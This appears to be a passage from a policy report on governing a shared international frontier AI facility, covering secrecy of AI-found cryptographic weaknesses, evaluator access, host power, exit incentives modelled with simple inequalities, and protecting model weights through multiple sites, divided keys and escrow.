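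Under CERN's rule, the attack would also have been published, but the facility would have had no power to withhold it if it had been practical. CERN has no reviewers for misuse, so the outside cryptographers might have seen the results only when everyone else did. Under the genome project's daily release, the attack could have been online before anyone had calculated how much computing it would take, and even an accurate headline about a new quantum attack might have frightened people away from the safer systems.

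ITER would also have published the result, after allowing a reasonable time to seek patents. Until then, its members would have relied on one another's promises. An intelligence agency that reads foreign messages might well describe its work as peaceful, and the ITER agreement has no definition of "peaceful" that could be used to dispute this.

How export law treated the result would have depended on whether Anthropic planned to publish it. Because it did, the US exemption for fundamental research would probably have covered the two weeks in which outsiders studied the work. If the company had instead shared the work with a few foreign experts and kept it confidential indefinitely, it would probably have lost the exemption and might have needed licences, as the bird flu researchers did.

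Under the space station's approach, partners would have received the practical advice, such as choosing the highest security level available, but not the mathematics. The partners could have marked the full proof and sent it to those who needed it for defence. But outside cryptographers could not have checked the advice without the proof. An access committee would have solved that problem by admitting qualified people, but it would have had to decide who was qualified.

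Equal licences would have given each member a claim to the findings and perhaps to the model that produced them. The model is more sensitive than the findings because whoever holds it can look for further weaknesses.

The handling of this case was closest to review before publication, and it went much better than the bird flu review. The cryptographers saw the work before it spread, and they could calculate roughly how dangerous it was, with some help from AI models. Biologists have no comparable way to calculate how a virus will behave in people. The case was also easy because the attack turned out to be harmless for now. Anthropic chose to ask for the review, but a shared facility should make such reviews compulsory.

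### The findings that stayed secret

A harder case came to light in the same week. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access and kept their methods secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December American agencies had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

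Secrecy proved hard to combine with a useful warning. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, told operators of sensitive government systems which cryptographic methods to stop using. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) compared this advice with the agency's usual recommendations and concluded the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. That conclusion may be wrong, but a warning specific enough to act on also gives attackers an idea of where to look, and hosted access would not prevent that.

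Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the secrecy for leaving security staff to plan expensive changes from hints and rumours. A rushed upgrade can itself bring down important systems.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the NSA has considered going further. The agency's ideas include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a first look at important findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at its request. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government had classified it. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

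If a shared facility were in the United States, rules like these could shut most members out of results that they had paid for and that their own scientists had produced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work, because encryption is important to national security. But Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

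Both have a point, because secrecy can give organisations time to prepare, but probably not much. Geo News reports that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027. Others could find the same weaknesses before many organisations have replaced the old methods. A shared facility would do better to tell every member's cyber-defence agency about a weakness on the same day and set a date for publication. Some members' spies might exploit the weakness before then, but if only the host knew, its spies alone would have that advantage.

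### Who can check what the facility keeps secret?

The strongest objection to all these restrictions is that they stop outsiders from finding mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to internal data, and METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

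Mowshowitz's commentary on METR's findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow progress. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress demand the rest.

A committee of the British Parliament did ask for the full version. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, declined to supply it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

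Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable, and it would apply even more to a facility that pooled several companies' methods. Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure still seems right, and a treaty could make it a rule. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This is useful because it lets readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Evaluators at a shared facility should have the same right, and a duty to give every member the full report.

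CIRG wants AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each. Secrecy tends to discourage this sharing even when nobody intends it to. A failed attack is evidence that a system is safe, but a facility that reviewed only its dangerous discoveries might never get round to publishing the reassuring ones.

### Poorer members and the power of the host

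Restrictions are also hardest on members with the fewest resources. A country without secure laboratories or specialists may fail an access committee's conditions, even if it has paid its share and supplied useful data. CFG's proposal for several tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology but give some countries fewer rights. Indonesia stopped sending flu samples over a similar complaint. The flu framework that followed reserves part of the vaccine supply for WHO. An AI facility could likewise reserve computing time for poorer members and pay to train their staff.

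Hosted access creates a different imbalance, between the state that holds the computers and everyone else. According to Abecassis and colleagues, a country that controls a model can copy the sensitive data that dependent countries send, make their service worse, cut them off or keep the best abilities for itself. They are describing reliance on American or Chinese systems, but a member that could only send queries to another member's data centre would face much the same risks.

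A treaty can forbid all of this, and independent auditors could check that the host was not reading other members' queries. Members could also encrypt the stored weights and divide the key, so that several governments would have to agree before anyone moved a copy. Neither audits nor encryption would stop the host from switching off the power in a crisis.

The only firm protection against that is a second complete copy in another member state. This would weaken the security of hosted access, because thieves and spies would have two sites to attack. But two well-guarded sites are much easier to defend than a copy in every member's capital, and most governments would probably want the second copy, despite the extra risk, before they let their hospitals or armies depend on the model.

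## Which exit rules would work for a shared AI facility?

A second complete copy of the model would protect members against the host, but the state that kept it could leave with something valuable. Whether the exit rules of CERN, ITER and the space station would keep members in an AI facility depends on what a departing member gains, what it loses and how quickly those gains and losses change.

### When a member would leave

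A simple inequality makes the choice easier to analyse. A member leaves when

K + A − D > S

K is the value of what a departing member can take with it, such as model weights, training methods and experienced staff. A is the value of going alone, D is what the member still owes, and S is the value of staying. Governments also respond to pride and party politics, as Austria did over CERN, but exit rules can do little about either.

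Suppose five states share a facility's budget of €10 billion a year equally, and one of them considers the three years after its possible exit. The figures are only illustrative:

- Staying: it values the facility's newest models at €4 billion a year and pays €2 billion, so three years are worth €6 billion.
- Going alone: it would use open-weight models, which anyone can download. They are somewhat behind the best. After running costs they are worth €1.5 billion a year to this state, or €4.5 billion in all.
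- Taking: its returning staff bring back knowledge worth €0.5 billion. A copy of the facility's weights would be worth another €1.5 billion, mostly in the months before open-weight models catch up.

| Billions of euros | Member with a copy | Member with only hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| What it can take (K) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Going alone (A) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| What it owes (D) | 0 | 0 |
| Total for leaving | 6.5 | 5.0 |
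| Total for staying (S) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Decision | Leaves | Stays |

Having a copy is enough to change the decision. An exit payment of more than €0.5 billion would change it back.

The payment matters even more to the other four states. If one state leaves and the others keep the budget at €10 billion, each pays €2.5 billion a year, and staying is worth only €4.5 billion to each. Even a member with only hosted access would then do better by leaving, so one exit could lead to others. If every departing member had to pay €2 billion, staying would be worth €5 billion to each of the four, and leaving only €3 billion.

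### How quickly a copy loses value

Under the rule at CERN and ITER, a member that gives notice in mid-March leaves 21 months later and keeps its rights until then. That is a long time in AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public 84 days after Fable 5, going by the release dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A facility working at that pace would produce seven newer versions during the notice period.

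Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives another measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. For closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, this length doubles about every 5.5 months. Over 21 months it would grow by a factor of

2^(21/5.5) ≈ 14

If a facility's model could handle a 12-hour task when the member gave notice, the model it had when the member left would be able to handle a task of about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work.

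So the timing of the member's last copy matters a great deal. If the facility stops handing over weights on the day the member gives notice, the member leaves with a model seven versions behind the newest. If the member's rights continue unchanged, it can copy the newest model on its last day.

Raschka estimates how long that newest copy would stay ahead of what anyone can download. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see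 and prepare for.

A stolen or licensed copy would therefore keep its lead for perhaps three to ten months. The lead could last longer if the copy was of a model the facility had not yet released, since Raschka's figures cover only public models. It would also last longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, consider that possible, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

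A member with only hosted access loses the newest model the day it leaves, but it can switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. When the gap is small, a copy of the newest model is less valuable and a member loses less by leaving. A facility whose models were only as good as those of the leading companies would have little power to keep its members, whatever its treaty required.

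### Why an old copy can still be dangerous

A copied model loses value relative to newer models, but it can still do everything it could do when someone took it. The holder can also remove its safeguards or train it further.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The gap is large, but an attacker can run a model many times. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that another downloadable model had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

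The danger added by the member's copy depends on what is already public. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, one more copy makes little difference. But developers may filter dangerous material out of the models they publish, as Moonshot did with hacking, and a facility's internal model might not have been filtered. In that case the copy could remain unusually dangerous long after it stopped being the best at ordinary work. Updates gradually protect computers against an old model's attacks, though many organisations are slow to install them. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer.

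### What each rule would change

| Rule | Term it changes | Verdict for an AI facility | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | K, which can grow or shrink during the wait | Works only if copying stops | Keep hosted access; end deliveries of weights and methods |
| Minimum term | Rules out a lawful exit for a time | Works if short | Match it to the life of the computers |
| Costs still owed | Raises D | Works | Collect a deposit in advance |
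| Continuing secrecy duties | Lowers K | Weak for weights, useful for documents | Tie them to the deposit and future access |
| Handover of essential parts | Lowers A and protects S for the others | Works for data, code and keys | Keep duplicates before anyone leaves |
| Host may not leave | Rules out the host's lawful exit | Fails alone | Spread control of sites and weights |
| Dependence on others' parts | Lowers A | Works, but not against a member with a copy | Make sure no member can train the next model alone |

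A notice period protects the budget and, combined with a freeze on copying, also lets the departing member's knowledge go out of date. ITER's drawings would age much less in 21 months than AI knowledge would. But the freeze only works if the state waits out the notice period, and Yugoslavia and Spain both left CERN a year early without apparent penalty. A state that left an AI facility overnight would have an up-to-date copy, so the surest rule is to give members no copies.

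With a new version of a model every 84 days, CERN's original minimum term of seven years would cover about 30 versions. Few governments could judge that far ahead whether the facility would still be useful to them. A term of four or five years, roughly the working life of the chips, would be easier to defend because members would commit only to equipment they had voted to buy. Even a binding term would not guarantee payment, since the United States cut its ITER budget while remaining a member.

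Money is the easiest thing to recover from a departing member if the facility already holds it. Each member could deposit a year's contribution on joining and forfeit the deposit if it left without paying its share of chip orders and electricity contracts. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, contains a plain-English draft treaty under which members would own shares in a joint project and receive profits. The draft has no withdrawal clause, but the other members could keep some of a departing state's shares to cover its debts.

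A handover clause like Canada's on the space station would suit a member that supplied something the others could not easily replace, such as medical records or specialised software. It would be harder to apply to a data centre on that member's territory, because the member's police and courts would control the building. The others would need working duplicates before the member left, and would probably have to pay for what they kept.

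Both sides have stayed in the station partnership because neither can operate safely without the other. An AI facility could create similar dependence if one member supplied the computers, another the electricity and a third much of the engineering staff. But this would not stop a member from leaving if it was satisfied with a copy of the current model.

### A host that cuts the others off

The host has the most to gain from breaking up the facility, because it can keep the buildings, the chips and every model stored in them. ITER's agreement prevents Euratom, the host, from withdrawing, but a similar rule would not stop an AI host from locking the other members out while formally remaining a member itself.

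The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly this can happen. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the Mythos restrictions. Fable became available again on 1 July.

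US law had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export, so hosted access had seemed safer from export control than sending weights abroad. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the Commerce Department already had the power to issue such letters but had never issued an order this broad. If a shared facility had received the same letter, it would have had to shut out the other member governments and perhaps the scientists they had sent to work there.

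European politicians reacted strongly. One German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Fortune, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that Washington meant to cut Europe off. It thinks officials were worried about safety and used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. That is plausible, since Americans lost access too and reports suggest that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. But whatever the motive, a hospital in Lyon that depended on one of the models would have lost access for 19 days.

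After a cut-off, the other members also trust the host less, which lowers S, and start building alternatives, which raises A. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States could deny GPS in a crisis was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A host's promise not to interfere probably wouldn't reassure the members of an AI facility either.

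### Several sites, divided keys and escrow

Forethought proposes placing half of the project's computers in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the United States seized its half, the other countries could continue with theirs, provided they also had a complete model. However, Abecassis and colleagues expect computers concentrated in one place to keep a slight performance advantage, and guarding more sites would cost more.

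Location alone may not determine who controls a data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that several governments can claim jurisdiction over the same one. Actual control depends on their power to enforce a claim and on the operating company's cooperation. An American company running a site in Finland might have to obey an order from the US government. The second site therefore needs to be in a different country and have a different owner.

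*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends guarding against theft by keeping weights in a few places whose security other parties can check. It warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. Two or three sites seem a reasonable compromise.

A divided key to the encrypted weights could work as follows. Suppose that any three of five members should be able to unlock them. The facility draws a random curve

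y = a + bx + cx²

where a is the key, and gives each member one point on the curve. Three points are enough to work out the whole curve, including a. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two members acting together learn nothing.

Forethought suggests a similar arrangement, "if technically feasible", in which two-thirds of the nine founding members must agree to unlock the weights. The United States would need five partners to agree, and any four members could block it. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, provides some evidence that divided keys work. It relies on keyholders from around the world to unlock the master key that secures the system.

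But ICANN's keyholders protect a short key that its staff seldom use, and a popular model has to run all day. The computers must decrypt the weights to run them, and a host with physical access might then copy them. Some chips can protect data during use, but Brundage judged this impractical for frontier models because a full-sized model would not fit in the protected area. Divided keys therefore protect stored backups better than they protect a model in daily use. They also let a few members block a restart when a hospital or an army urgently needs the model.

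Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members a switch that could shut down the computers. This would make seizing the facility less attractive, but every switch could lead to accidents or blackmail. If each of five members had a 1% chance each year of using its switch wrongly, the facility would face about a 5% chance each year of an unjustified shutdown. The switches would not affect copies the host had already made, and engineers with control of the building might eventually bypass them.

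Escrow would deal more directly with a cut-off. A neutral organisation would store an encrypted copy of the newest model, with the software and instructions for running it, and release it to the other members if the host denied them service for an agreed time. The organisation would need a new copy every few months, and the members would need enough spare chips to run it. The host would also have to license the transfer abroad before any dispute began, because its export law could otherwise stop the copy from reaching the escrow site.

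No shared frontier facility has tested any of these remedies. The best real evidence that partners can restrain each other comes from the space station, where each side controls working equipment. This suggests that a second site with its own computers would work better than divided keys or switches in the host's building. The host would still have a copy of the model, so a second site would protect the other members' access better than it would prevent misuse.

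### Staff who return home

If a state withdrew, its researchers would take home what they had learned, and a freeze on copying could not prevent that. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract scientists back from American companies, and estimate that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many researchers would see their time at the facility as one stage of a career.

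Their knowledge would probably stay useful longer than any particular model. A method for selecting training data could remain useful for several generations of models, especially to a state that already had computers. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that American controls on encryption in the 1990s failed as knowledge spread through publications and software. They expect experts who change jobs to weaken AI controls in a similar way.

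Dividing training secrets among teams, as Brundage suggests, would help, but it would also make mistakes harder to notice. A permanent ban on similar work would be worse, because few good researchers would agree to it.

Paid leave before a new job seems more workable. Six months is long enough for about two new versions of the model to appear, so details of the latest version a departing employee knew would lose much of their value. For 200 staff earning €500,000 a year, the leave would cost €50 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The facility could also let a departing state's citizens stay as employees, much as CERN helped some Russian physicists to find posts elsewhere. The state would then bring home less expertise than it had hoped.

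### Can secrecy duties bind a state?

A company can sue a former employee who reveals its secrets, but a facility would find it much harder to act against a government. A former space station partner must still protect technical data, but the other partners cannot force it into arbitration. Even at CERN, where disputes can go to the International Court of Justice, a favourable judgment would not let anyone search a former member's data centres.

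The other members would also struggle to prove a breach. A state could promise to delete its weights but secretly keep a copy on a few drives, or it could train a second model on the first one's answers and then destroy the original. A close resemblance between its next national model and the facility's would justify questions but might not convince a judge.

The remaining members could more easily withhold things the departing state still wanted. For example, they could return its deposit in stages and offer hosted access for as long as it let inspectors visit its main computing sites. A former member may also have reason to protect its reputation in case it wants to rejoin, as Spain did at CERN and the United States did at ITER. These measures would work best on a state that left over money. They would do little to restrain a state that left to build weapons, because it would expect to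 lose the others' help anyway.

### Would strict terms keep states out?

One objection is that governments will not join a facility they cannot easily leave, since they might have to commit billions to a technology that could change completely before their next election. Abecassis and colleagues want flexible forms of participation, from founding member to research partner, partly so that more countries can take part.

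The inequality shows when this worry is justified. If a state thinks it will need to leave with probability p, joining is worth

(1 − p) × S + p × (K + A − D)

and it should join only if this exceeds A. Take the earlier figures for a member with hosted access. A state that sees an even chance of leaving would refuse any exit payment above €2 billion, while one that sees a one-in-four chance would accept up to €5 billion. Strict terms therefore mostly deter governments that already have doubts.

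Some of those governments might still be valuable members, because they may have good researchers or useful data. Lenient terms can also put states off, since each has to worry about covering the costs of members that leave. ITER attracted seven members despite its strict financial terms, and CERN grew from 12 to 25 with much lighter ones, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to show whether strict or lenient terms attract more members.

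Research partners could pay less, leave at short notice and have no say over large purchases, while full members shared the cost of the computers they voted to buy. That would answer much of the objection about money. The rule against copies is harder to relax, because one careless or hostile member could leak the model, which would affect all the others. A state that could neither keep a copy nor count on continued access would have good reason not to join, so the second site and the host's export licence would have to be in place before states were asked to join.
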